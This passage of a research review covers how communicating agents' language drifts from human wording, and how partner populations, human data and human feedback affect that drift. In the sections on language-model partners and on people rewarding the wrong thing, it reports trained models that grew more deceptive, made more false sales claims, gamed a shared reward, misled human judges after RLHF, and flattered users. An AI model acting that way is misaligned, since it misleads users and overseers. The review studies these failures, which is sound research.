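Forty-five students took part in the human test described earlier, in which each agent played as both speaker and listener. In both roles, the growing-buffer agents did significantly better with people than agents trained by any other method, and came closest to the score of two people playing together. The methods ranked in the same order in a smaller test of the German game, with 100 messages.

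The speaker's result is stronger because a student had to use its message to choose a photograph among ten, which directly tests intelligibility. However, the speaker could not see the other nine photographs, so it had fewer opportunities than a speaker in the Abstract Scenes game to attach private meanings to the differences between pictures.

The messages used to test the listener were easier to understand than ordinary human language. The researchers had five other students play the game with each student's message, and kept the message only if at least four of the five games had the same result. They also removed messages whose BLEU score against the recorded caption was below 30. The first rule removes ambiguous descriptions, and the second removes descriptions worded unlike the captions the agents had learned from. The agents' scores with human speakers are therefore weak evidence of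 how they would cope with ambiguous or unusual wording.

### What the population adds and what the human data add

In the image game, every method had the same 5,000 captions, so the differences in BLEU come from how the methods used them. Self-play with a single partner scored 1.9 points higher than imitation, and the growing buffer scored another 3.2 points higher. A population did not always help, since the static one scored 0.7 points below the single pair.

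Both methods that clearly beat the single pair repeatedly used models trained on human data. One reset some of its agents to the imitation model, and the other trained every new agent on the captions before storing it. With batches of 1,024, the 25 supervised steps in each round amount to about five passes through the 5,000 captions. Some of the benefit credited to the population may therefore come from frequent supervised training. Training a single pair on the same supervised schedule would show how much of the benefit does.

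A pair trained only on the reward, without human data, had a BLEU score near zero. It was the best at the image game when the other methods had only 2,000 captions to learn from, but not when they had 5,000. More human data thus improved task success as well as language, at least in this game.

Lowe and colleagues most cleanly separate the effect of the population from that of the human data, because they kept the population size the same and varied the data. They distilled one student from 50 agents trained on 1,000 captions and another from 50 agents trained on 10,000. Both students did well with agents from their own population that they had not met before, but the student with more data did significantly better with an expert that used English. Training with many agents produced a student that could communicate with others of its kind, and the human data determined how much of their common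 language was English.

They also asked whether a good enough population could make up for introducing human data late. In a simpler game, the speaker describes an object with six properties, such as shape and colour, each with ten possible values. The target language is artificial and has one word for each of the 60 values. The researchers generated 50 other languages with exactly the same structure but with the words assigned differently, distilled a student from them, and then taught it the target language. This student needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one distilled from agents that had seen the examples first.

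A still smaller game, with one property and ten words, suggests why. A pair that trains on the examples first learns the right meanings for some words, and the pair then finds sensible meanings for the rest through self-play. A pair that starts with self-play invents meanings for all ten words. Supervised updates then correct only the words in the examples, so two words can end up with the same meaning. The pair's own code no longer works, and the pair still hasn't learned the target language.

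### Language models with varied partners

Large language models are first trained on far more human text than these small networks, so their messages would have to drift further into a private code before people could no longer read them. Their developers have also begun to train them with varied partners, mainly to stop agents from exploiting a single partner.

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the growing buffer. In it, one model learns to sell cars by telephone while a second learns to play the customer. The seller succeeds if the customer agrees to further contact on WeChat. Each model has its own reward, and the customer's depends on how realistically it behaves. In 70% of iterations, each model trains with the current version of the other. In the rest, one model trains with a stored earlier version of the other. The customer also updates half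 as often as the seller.

The test paired each seller with a customer played by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. Each of 500 customer profiles received three calls.

| Training of the seller (9 billion parameters) | Profiles with at least one success | Profiles with three successes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded calls | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| One fixed customer, an imitation model | 78.8% | 10.4% |
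| One fixed customer, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 19.6% |
| Three fixed customers, all large general models | 64.2% | 5.0% |
| A learning customer and its stored versions | 89.6% | 23.8% |

Training with three fixed partners worked far worse than training with one, and hardly better than imitation. The researchers suspect that what the seller learned from two of the customers interfered with what it learned from the third. This is evidence against the idea that more partners always help, although it comes from a single set of three. The seller had about 4,000 conversations with each customer, and longer training might have given a different result.

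The experiment also shows language decay in a large model. Without the stored versions and the slower customer updates, the seller's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations and its speech turned into repetitive templates. The researchers removed both safeguards at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. In another version, the two models shared a single reward and settled into patterns that raised it without making real sales. The success rate with the GPT-5.5 customer fell to 38.0%.

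Wang, Cai and colleagues also trained two negotiators on the game of books, hats and balls, starting from general language models and using no human negotiations. The two agents reached a deal in 97.4% of games with each other, but each reached one in only about 71% of games with a copy of itself, which suggests that the trained pair shared habits specific to them. With GLM-5.2, a model neither had trained with, they reached deals in 94.8% and 92.9% of games, compared with 88.4% for the best agent trained against one fixed partner.

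No people talked to these agents, so the results do not show how readable the messages stayed. A penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helped keep them readable. Two annotators read 200 of the sales calls, but they judged whether the customer had really consented, which is better evidence about GPT-5.5's sentences than the seller's. For a smaller seller with 4 billion parameters, training with the learning customer instead of one fixed imitation customer raised the success rate from 37.2% to 53.4%, but it also raised the share of calls with false claims from 9.7% to 28.6%.

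Instructions can also vary a partner's behaviour. *CollabBench* (2026) describes a model trained to play cooperative games with DeepSeek-V3.1, which takes on many player profiles. But one model writes all the partner's messages, so the trained model can still learn language habits that work only with DeepSeek-V3.1.

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), language models debate mathematical problems, and their partners vary only during testing. The training method makes the models robust to a partner that behaves badly. When models of different sizes from separate runs worked together, joint accuracy was up to 19.27% higher than with ordinary joint training. Joint accuracy doesn't measure whether a person could follow the debate.

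Some methods train without varied partners and use other ways to keep messages understandable. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model plays every member of a team. Each member knows part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the best option by sharing facts. Hand-written rules and a frozen copy of a language model, Qwen3-8B, extract the facts from each message, and the reward depends on how much those facts help the other members. The frozen model works like a frozen listener, since a fact it can't extract earns no reward. A penalty also keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

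After training, the largest of the three models disclosed 74.3% of its private facts in one unseen task, up from 68.5%, and 65.8% of its messages responded to a teammate, up from 59.4%. Both measures concern what the messages contain, and no people tested whether they could use the messages.

A model kept close to its starting point during training can still mislead people with messages they understand. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a single model learned to bargain by playing both sides, with an explicit anchor to its original behaviour. Its language stayed bland, but its offers went past the point at which the other side should have walked away, and the two sides together ended up worse off than before training. Reinforcement learning also made the agents more deceptive.

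## Partner populations without human data

Every successful image-game population in the previous section learned from human captions at some point. A variety of partners might be enough without human data. The best evidence for this comes from a cooking game in which the players act together but do not talk.

### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players the same reward. The game has five kitchens that call for different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks walk around a ring and block each other unless they both go the same way.

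The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained an imitation model on half of the games and a separate test model on the other half. An agent then trained by reinforcement learning, first in self-play and then increasingly with the imitation model as its partner. Two comparison agents trained without human data, one in self-play and the other in a small population.

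Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the others in the other two. The agents trained without human data were inflexible. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other.

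Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with the imitation model helps only because the model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent. That randomness could prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not the model resembles people. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent should have been more robust but had the same faults.

### Fictitious Co-Play

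The rival explanation looked stronger two years later, when Strouse, McKee and colleagues (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021) trained an agent for the same kind of kitchens with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play.

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from its own random start.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and the final one.
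3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

The random starts produce different habits, such as which way to walk around the ring, and the three copies differ in skill. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in a population of 32 agents that learned together, or with a model that imitated people. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

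Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen for that imitation model, compared with about 16 for the earlier one, and also used only half for the training partner. They report that their imitation models performed about as well as the earlier ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two. The result shows that varied partners can beat an imitation built from a handful of games, but it doesn't show how they would compare with one built from thousands.

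A further experiment shows which kind of variety mattered. The table gives average deliveries per game with three kinds of test partner.

| Test partner | All three copies of each partner | Final copies only | Final copies only, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

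When trained without the less skilled copies, the agent made less than half as many deliveries with the imitation of people, and significantly fewer with real people. One likely reason is that people stand still much more often than fully trained agents do, so an agent trained only with experts is unprepared for them. The number of partners mattered less. Deliveries with the imitation of people rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

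### Newer results with people

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play learn from the same reward, so they vary only in ways that the reward allows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so every well-trained partner makes onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts on tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners when people approach a task in ways its reward doesn't encourage.

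Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that an agent trained in many kitchens might do well with people after self-play alone, because it would need more general habits. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 experiment by Jha and others supported this guess. Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a few self-play agents across many generated kitchens, kept copies from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent with these partners in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner.

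Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. It scored significantly higher than all five, including Fictitious Co-Play, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it the most adaptable. Its training partners were no more varied than those of Fictitious Co-Play, scoring 0.30 against 0.31 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. The method with the most varied partners, at 0.43, did worse with people. The variety of kitchens and the prediction task may therefore have mattered more than extra variety among the partners. The study did not include an agent trained with a partner that imitates people.

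Agents trained without human data still work better with each other than with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained against varied, imperfect partners. The agents collided with people less often, but scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents, which the researchers attributed to differences in the players' experience. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a compromise that limits the training partners' perception and movement, based on research on human physiology. When the procedure for generating test partners changed, agents trained with these partners performed no worse, while Fictitious Co-Play did. The agents had not yet been tested with people.

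### Replacing listeners in an invented language

Researchers have tried similar variety with agents that invent a language from nothing. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) used a reference game with 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The speaker described an object with two letters from an alphabet of eight, and the listener picked it out from five objects. Every 6,000 training steps, an untrained listener replaced the old one, so the speaker had to teach its code 50 times.

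New listeners learned a speaker's code faster if the speaker's listener had been replaced during training than if the speaker had kept the same listener throughout. The codes were also more regular. Li and Bowling measured this by topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are, which is 1 for a perfectly regular code. It averaged 0.59 with replacement and 0.51 without, over 1,000 runs.

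They expected a group of listeners to strengthen the effect, but the group weakened it. With ten listeners replaced one at a time, topographic similarity stayed around 0.56, and new listeners learned the code more slowly than when the speaker had trained with a single listener at a time. When a lone listener is replaced, the pair's success drops to 20%, which is chance, and the speaker tries new messages until it finds some the newcomer can learn. When one of ten is replaced, success drops only to about 82%, so the speaker has little reason to change. Replacing all ten at once brought topographic similarity back to 0.59.

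### Learning speeds and group size

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* that larger groups of identical agents did not develop better languages. Regularity and agreement between speakers stayed almost constant, and the agents did somewhat worse at describing new objects. The researchers then gave each agent its own learning speed by varying how often it updated after a game. With these varied speeds, as groups grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, the speakers came to use nearly the same language, regularity rose by 22%, and results varied less from run to run.

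Fast speakers paired with slow listeners had the best languages. A slow listener is almost a fixed target, so several fast speakers paired with it tend to find the same solution. But the large mixed groups did not beat the best small group, whose two speeds the researchers had tuned directly.

Larger games led to the same conclusion about population size. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained agents to pick a photograph out of 1,024. The table shows the agents' accuracy on new images.

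| Training | Faces | General photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Fifty speaker-listener pairs did no better than ten. Performance improved when speakers copied the most successful speaker in a sample during training and when listeners voted at test time.

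Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why population size alone changes little. In standard training, each listener learns from every speaker it meets. Suppose one speaker calls a cat "7" and another calls it "12". As long as no speaker uses either number for anything else, a listener can learn both words, and training doesn't push either speaker to change. If every listener hears every speaker, all listeners have the same best strategy, which is to infer the object from the mixture of all the speakers' usages. The group's combined reward then has the same form as a single pair's, whatever the group's size.

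Their remedy is to have each listener learn only from its own speaker, while speakers still earn rewards from other listeners. A listener can no longer pick up its neighbours' words, so the speakers have to agree. They tested this with 20 speaker-listener pairs in a ring, where each pair trained only with its two neighbours. The table shows success with neighbours and with pairs farther away.

| Game | Training | Neighbours | Pairs never met |
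|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Standard | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| Photographs | Listeners learn only from their own speaker | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Objects with four attributes | Standard | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Objects with four attributes | Listeners learn only from their own speaker | 99.8% | 40.4% |

With this change, populations of 20 had clearly more regular languages than populations of 5, whereas under standard training size made almost no difference. The agents learned to communicate with strangers, but only those from the same population.

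### Why actions and words differ

The kitchen's layout and the game's rules leave few sensible ways to play. In the ring, a person will walk either clockwise or anticlockwise. If each self-play agent settles on a direction at random, the chance that all 32 pick the same one is about one in two billion. An agent trained with them has therefore almost certainly met both conventions, and it can see which way its partner is walking. Many actions, such as putting an onion in the pot to make soup, also work whatever the partner believes.

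A word has an effect only if the listener knows what it means, and the task does not favour any particular meaning. If 32 agents each settled at random on one of the 3,628,800 equally good codes for ten objects, the chance that any of them used the English code would be about 1 in 113,000. Even an agent that could adapt would learn little from a single round, because a round reveals the meaning of at most one word.

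The same problem appears in games where actions serve as signals. Carroll and colleagues describe agents for the card game Hanabi that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would understand immediately.

Some signals resemble what they stand for. Without a shared language, people point at the object they want or hold up fingers to show how many. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that networks which directly compare the features of possible signals with the features of what they see tend to discover such links. The agents coordinated with people without training on any human data. This works for numbers and positions, but not for a word like "onion", which doesn't resemble what it stands for.

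### Making an invented code useful to people

One option is to write a dictionary of the agents' code after training. Its length depends on how regular the code is. In one of Li and Bowling's codes, with a topographic similarity of 0.97, the first letter gave the colour and the second the shape, so "dg" meant a green square and "gd" a yellow star. The dictionary would need 13 entries for 32 objects, covering eight colour letters, four shape letters and one exception. An irregular code would need 32 entries. The agents would also have to stop learning once the dictionary was complete, or it would go out of date.

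Most codes are less tidy. The average score after listener replacement was 0.59. The codes that Chaabouni and colleagues' agents invented for general photographs scored below 0.2, though the researchers doubt that the measure suits photographs. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni's *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* describes a code invented by two networks as only partially interpretable, so a dictionary for it would have gaps.

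New listeners can learn an invented code by practice. After 10,000 training steps with frozen speakers that Chaabouni and colleagues had trained in single pairs, they found the right face 84% of the time. But these listeners were neural networks, and a person can't practise on that scale. Neither the listener-replacement experiments nor the three studies of learning speed and group size tested the codes with people. In the closest test, by Lazaridou and colleagues, people did no better than guessing, but they had no dictionary for the code.

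The other option is to teach the agents human language afterwards. But the experiment by Lowe and colleagues with late examples suggests that a developer with enough human data to correct a code the agents invented would do better to start with those data.

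## Training with people in the loop

Frozen listeners, ensembles and populations all stand in for people, and an agent can exploit their quirks. When people play the partner, the agent gets no reward for using a private code unless they understand it. But people can't play nearly as many games as a model can, so developers usually train in rounds.

1. Train a starting model on a modest set of human recordings, so that people can work with it at all.
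2. Let people play with the model for hundreds or thousands of games, without changing it.
3. Record every message, what the person did next, and any feedback they gave.
4. Turn the records into training examples, each with a reward or a correction.
5. Update the model on all the examples collected so far, and go back to step 2.

A correction shows a model what it should have done, while a reward only scores the action it took. If a listener model picks the wrong picture out of ten, a reward of −1 rules out that picture and leaves nine, whereas a correction identifies the right one. The model therefore learns more per game from corrections, but they take people more effort to give.

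The developer also has to decide when people take part. They can play in every round, or only occasionally between long stretches of self-play. They can respond to a random selection of games, or only to those that seem unlike the games the model has trained on.

### Instructions that improve as people follow them

Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, used CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards in a 3D landscape. The leader sees the whole landscape and writes instructions, while the follower sees only what is ahead. In this study, the leader was a program. A fixed planner chose the follower's path, and a neural network put the path into words. The network started from part of GPT-2 and 7,147 examples from games between people. A person then tried to follow the instruction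 without seeing the plan.

Afterwards the person saw a map of the path they had walked and said whether they had followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct, and whether the instruction was grammatical. Three rules turned these answers into training examples.

- If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the planned path.
- If both were yes, it became a positive example for the path the person had actually walked.
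- If both were yes and the person had also carried out the plan, it became a positive example for the planned path too.

Pairing the instruction with the path the person walked directly counters drift in word meaning. If the program writes "tree" when the plan leads to a pond, and the person walks to a tree, the program gets an example that pairs "tree" with a path to a tree.

Each example moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

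w · y · ∇θ log P(x | s, p; θ)

where x is the instruction, s the state of the game, p the path, and y is +1 or −1. The weight w is 1 for a positive example. For a negative one, it is the instruction's current probability divided by its probability when the network wrote it. An instruction that has fallen from 10% to 1% therefore gets a weight of 0.1.

Without this weight, training could keep lowering log P forever, because log P has no lower limit, and a few bad instructions would dominate the updates. Since P ∇log P = ∇P, the weighted update lowers the probability itself, which cannot go below zero. Kojima and colleagues found that training on negative examples without the weight produced a largely unusable system.

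They ran 14 rounds of about 100 games each, with 27,031 instructions in all.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People completed the intended task | 44.7% | 79.3% |
| People thought they had followed the instruction correctly | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| People judged the instruction grammatical | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| People completed tasks that involved three cards | 1.6% | 32.9% |

People's practice does not explain the gain. The researchers brought the original network back in the last round without telling anyone which version they were playing with, and it again scored about 45%. A network trained for longer on the original human examples reached only 49.6%.

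The program's instructions also got shorter, its vocabulary shrank, and it more often left out landmarks that people needed to find a card. Instructions that were too vague rose from about 5.5% to 7% of all instructions, which is within sampling error. They made up 8 of 100 faulty instructions examined from the earlier round and 26 of 100 from the later one, but faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8% of the total.

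Kojima and colleagues suggest two causes. The network trained more and more on its own sentences, which reinforced its choice of words. People may also have made up for missing details by exploring until they found the card. They could then honestly answer yes to both questions, and the vague instruction would become a positive example. Their extra effort would hide the speaker's faults, much as the negotiation partner did by agreeing too easily, though to a lesser degree.

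### Feedback while the agent is acting

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, reversed the roles in CerealBar. People wrote instructions for a program to carry out and could press a button at any moment to rate its behavior as good or bad. Each action's score was the sign of the total feedback that arrived before the next action, allowing 0.2 seconds for the person's reaction time.

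Only 63.1% of actions received feedback this way, so the researchers gave each action without feedback the value of the next action that had feedback, if that action came within eight steps. This raised the share to 82.2%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong both before and after.

Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the program carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. When the first and last versions played side by side at the end, the first scored 70.4%, up from 66.7%, and the last scored 83.6%. People's adaptation therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 16.9 points between 66.7% and 83.6%, or about a fifth.

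The program wrote no messages, so its language could not drift, but people changed what they asked for. The share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share that named one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. A pair can therefore improve partly because the person learns what to avoid, which a newcomer would not know.

The amount of human data used at the start mattered a good deal. In a shorter experiment, a version that started with about a quarter of the data scored 34.8% at first and 64.2% after five rounds, still below the other versions' starting score of 70.6%. People rated only 2% of their first games with it positively. Discarding the negative feedback also slowed learning. The program scored 76.8% in the fourth round without that feedback, compared with 81.0% when it used all of the feedback.

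### When people's own words enter the training data

The best evidence on drift comes from *COGEN* (Gul and Artzi, 2024). One model, IDEFICS2-8B, played both roles in a reference game with ten tangrams, abstract figures built from the same seven pieces. Training started from 104 successful games between people, followed by four rounds of games with people. Each version of the model played 2,000 games per role in the first round and another 500 in each later round.

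In the baseline version, the speaker learned only from its own descriptions and the listener only from its own guesses. The full version added two links between the roles.

One was data sharing. When the model picked the right picture from a person's description, that description also became a positive example for the model as speaker. The model's own successful descriptions became examples for it as listener.

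The other was joint inference, in which each role checks the other. The listener chooses the picture t with the highest value of

P_listener(t | u)^½ × P_speaker(u | t)^½

where u is the description. In an invented example, the listener gives two pictures probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so by itself it would choose the first. But the speaker would write this description for them with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The products are 0.07 and 0.13, and the model chooses the second picture. As speaker, the model drafts several descriptions and favours those from which its own listener would find the target, much like the rerankers in the Abstract Scenes game.

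| Version | People understood it, round 1 | People understood it, round 4 | It understood people, round 1 | It understood people, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.5% | 61.0% | 42.6% | 58.0% |
| Full | 52.0% | 78.1% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

The last round had 3,500 games per role, which puts the margin of error on each score below 2 points, so the full version's 17-point lead as a speaker is not due to chance. Practice by the players explains little of the improvement, because when the researchers brought back the original full version in the last round, people understood it only 2.6 points better than before.

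Gul and Artzi also compared the descriptions with human ones using MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of texts are. Over the four rounds, the baseline's descriptions became less similar to human ones, while the full version's became more similar. Data sharing had the largest effect on this similarity.

The baseline therefore drifted away from human wording even as people understood it increasingly well. A reward from human listeners makes messages more useful but doesn't keep their wording human, because a speaker that learns only from its own successes gets no examples of how people would phrase the same message. Human-written descriptions provide those examples. However, data sharing also gave the speaker more data to learn from, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of human wording from that of extra data.

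Sharing did not prevent every loss. All versions used fewer distinct words as training went on, although the full version lost the fewest. The baseline also became less likely to vary its description of a figure when the other nine pictures changed. This is a loss of pragmatic skill, because a good description depends on which pictures the listener might confuse with the target.

### Corrections before rewards

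In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) combined corrections with rewards to train a system that books cinema tickets. The system had to work out the film, cinema, date, time and number of tickets the user wanted. After supervised learning, it got all five right 84.6% of the time on test recordings but only 50.5% of the time in live conversations with new phrasings. One misunderstanding could lead to a situation that didn't occur in the recordings, where the system made further mistakes.

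The system held conversations on its own, and after each turn an expert user corrected its record of what the user wanted. The corrected conversations joined the training data. After 500 of them, the system's accuracy in live conversations rose from 50.5% to 67.5%. It then learned from rewards, gaining 15 points for a successful booking and losing one point per turn. Corrections followed by rewards led to more successful bookings than rewards alone. A system that learned from rewards without any supervised stage still rarely succeeded after 10,000 conversations.

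Despite the title, a simulated user took part in the conversations in both stages, and people only rated the results. Three judges rated each turn of 100 conversations per version from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.99 after supervised learning, 4.38 after corrections, and 4.60 after corrections and rewards. The experiment is evidence for the order of training, but it has no bearing on language drift because the system filled in fixed sentence templates.

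### Teaching the frozen partner

A developer can also use corrections to repair the agent's training partner. Kwon and colleagues did this in the game of books, hats and balls, where reinforcement learning against a frozen imitation model had produced agents that kept repeating unfair proposals. Their method has these steps.

1. Train the agent against the imitation model by reinforcement learning, as before.
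2. Score how unfamiliar each negotiation was to the partner.
3. Give the 500 most unfamiliar negotiations to an expert, who takes over the partner's side and finishes them against the agent.
4. Add these negotiations to the partner's training data, retrain the partner, and return to step 1.

The score for negotiation *n* is

sₙ = min over t of log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

where the xₜ are the agent's moves, c is the number and value of the items, and p is the probability the partner's model gives each move. One surprising move is enough to flag a negotiation. If the least expected move had a probability of 2%, the score is log 0.02 = −3.9. If it had a probability of 30%, the score is −1.2, and the negotiation is less likely to reach the expert.

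When the agent badgers the partner with a bad offer, the expert's replies show the partner how to refuse it or walk away, so badgering earns less the next time. The expert's replies affect the agent only through the partner's behaviour, so the agent can keep looking for new strategies. When the researchers also trained the agent directly on the expert's negotiations, it reached more efficient deals but gained less for itself.

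The expert was a model trained on the full set of human negotiations, while the agent and partner had started from the low-variety selection. In simulation, the agent outscored its opponent by a wider margin than an agent trained with supervised updates mixed in did, and its deals were more often Pareto optimal than those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. But that opponent was the expert that had taught the partner, so it was not a held-out partner.

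The test with 101 people is therefore more informative. Each person negotiated with all the agents in random order, and the agents' ranking was the same. But people outscored every agent on average, including the expert. Kwon and colleagues infer that people bargain harder than the recorded negotiations suggest.

Whether to select unfamiliar cases depends on the starting data. When the researchers began with more varied recordings, randomly chosen negotiations made better teaching material than the most unfamiliar ones, because the unfamiliar ones were less likely to be efficient deals. With the poorest recordings, choosing negotiations by their novelty score worked well. Even without any recordings, the method's agent learned to hold negotiations averaging 12 moves, while ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improved and averaged 5.9.

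The experiment did not test drift in wording, because the two sides exchanged coded moves. Applied to sentences, the same score would probably flag broken grammar and meaningless tokens, because a listener trained on human text assigns them low probability. It would probably miss "Mike has a hat", an ordinary sentence whose private meaning comes from how the listener uses it. To find such messages, a developer would have to select the games in which the model succeeds and people fail.

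Replacing the expert model with people looks feasible, though Kwon and colleagues have not tried it. They estimate that an annotation takes less than a minute, so 50 people could each do ten in about ten minutes. The total human effort depends on how many rounds of annotation a system needs.

### What the comparisons leave open

None of these experiments compares self-play alone with self-play interleaved with games against people, so the effect of occasional human rounds on language drift is unknown. In CerealBar and the tangram game, people took part in every round of training. Liu and colleagues trained on corrections first and rewards later, without alternating, and used the same simulated user throughout. The alternating schedules of Lowe and colleagues used recorded captions, which contain human wording but no human reactions to the agent's messages.

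A direct test would need at least three groups that start from the same model and play the same number of games. The first would train only by self-play, the second would alternate self-play with games against people, and the third would alternate self-play with supervised updates on new human recordings. New people would then test each group. The third group is needed because games with people can help simply by exposing the model to human wording, as the tangram game suggests.

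Reinforcement learning from people can also beat supervised learning on extra human examples. Kojima and colleagues compared the two for seven rounds, adding equal amounts of data to each system. The system that learned from followers had a consistently higher overall completion rate, possibly because its examples came from the planner's own paths, whereas the human-written instructions described paths that people had chosen.

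### People can reward the wrong thing

In a reference game, the computer can check whether the listener picked the right picture, so a message that misleads the listener gets no reward. In most conversations nobody knows the right answer at the time, so the reward has to depend on what people think of the reply. The system can then get more reward by being more convincing.

Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly, and people approve of 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 75%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve of 70% of them, the approval rate rises to 84% even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed.

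Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The wording was ordinary English throughout, so a measure of fluency would not have detected the problem.

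Something similar can happen when a company trains a model on its users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check.

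Ratings can also differ from results in less harmful ways. In the negotiation test by Kwon and colleagues, people rated the agent trained with a mix of reinforcement learning and supervised updates among the most effective, although it gained less for itself than the more aggressive agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding agents for such ratings would have favoured the pleasant negotiator over the one that won more points, which may be a fault in a seller's agent but right for a mediator.

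Rewarding a model based on people's actions avoids much of this, but only if those actions reflect the people's own interests. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for quick success could persuade someone to choose a product by withholding important information about it. The person would understand the message, and their choice would be logged as a success.

### Shorthand that others may not follow

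A system that keeps talking to the same person can also develop usages that only the two of them share. People often do this, as when two colleagues shorten "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" to "the patio".

Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker model to be both brief and understood, and it developed such shorthand with people. Each game had 20 turns, and every image came up five times. In one game, two of the photographs had kites, and the model soon stopped mentioning kites because that didn't help tell the two apart. With tangrams, it dropped details such as "with triangle tail" after the listener had learned which figure it meant. Like people, it tended to drop function words such as "the" and "of" first.

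By the fourth repetition of an image, people responded 52% faster to the agent's descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to its descriptions of tangrams. Over a game with tangrams, the agent's messages became 29% shorter and people's success rose by 27%. However, the researchers did not show the late messages to anyone who had missed the earlier ones, so it is unclear how well a newcomer would understand them.

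An experiment on shorthand between people gives some idea of what to expect. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) took descriptions from games in which groups of two to six people described the same 12 tangrams to each other for six rounds. They showed these descriptions, out of context, to people who had not played. These people picked the right tangram 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

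Descriptions from the last round were somewhat harder for outsiders to understand than those from the first. In a second experiment, where groups differed more in how freely players could reply to each other, the odds of a correct answer were 0.64 times as high for the last round as for the first. If outsiders got 62% of early descriptions right, they would get about 51% of late ones right. The effect varied with how the groups had communicated and was smaller than the differences between individual figures. Outsiders did best with descriptions that resembled those of other groups.

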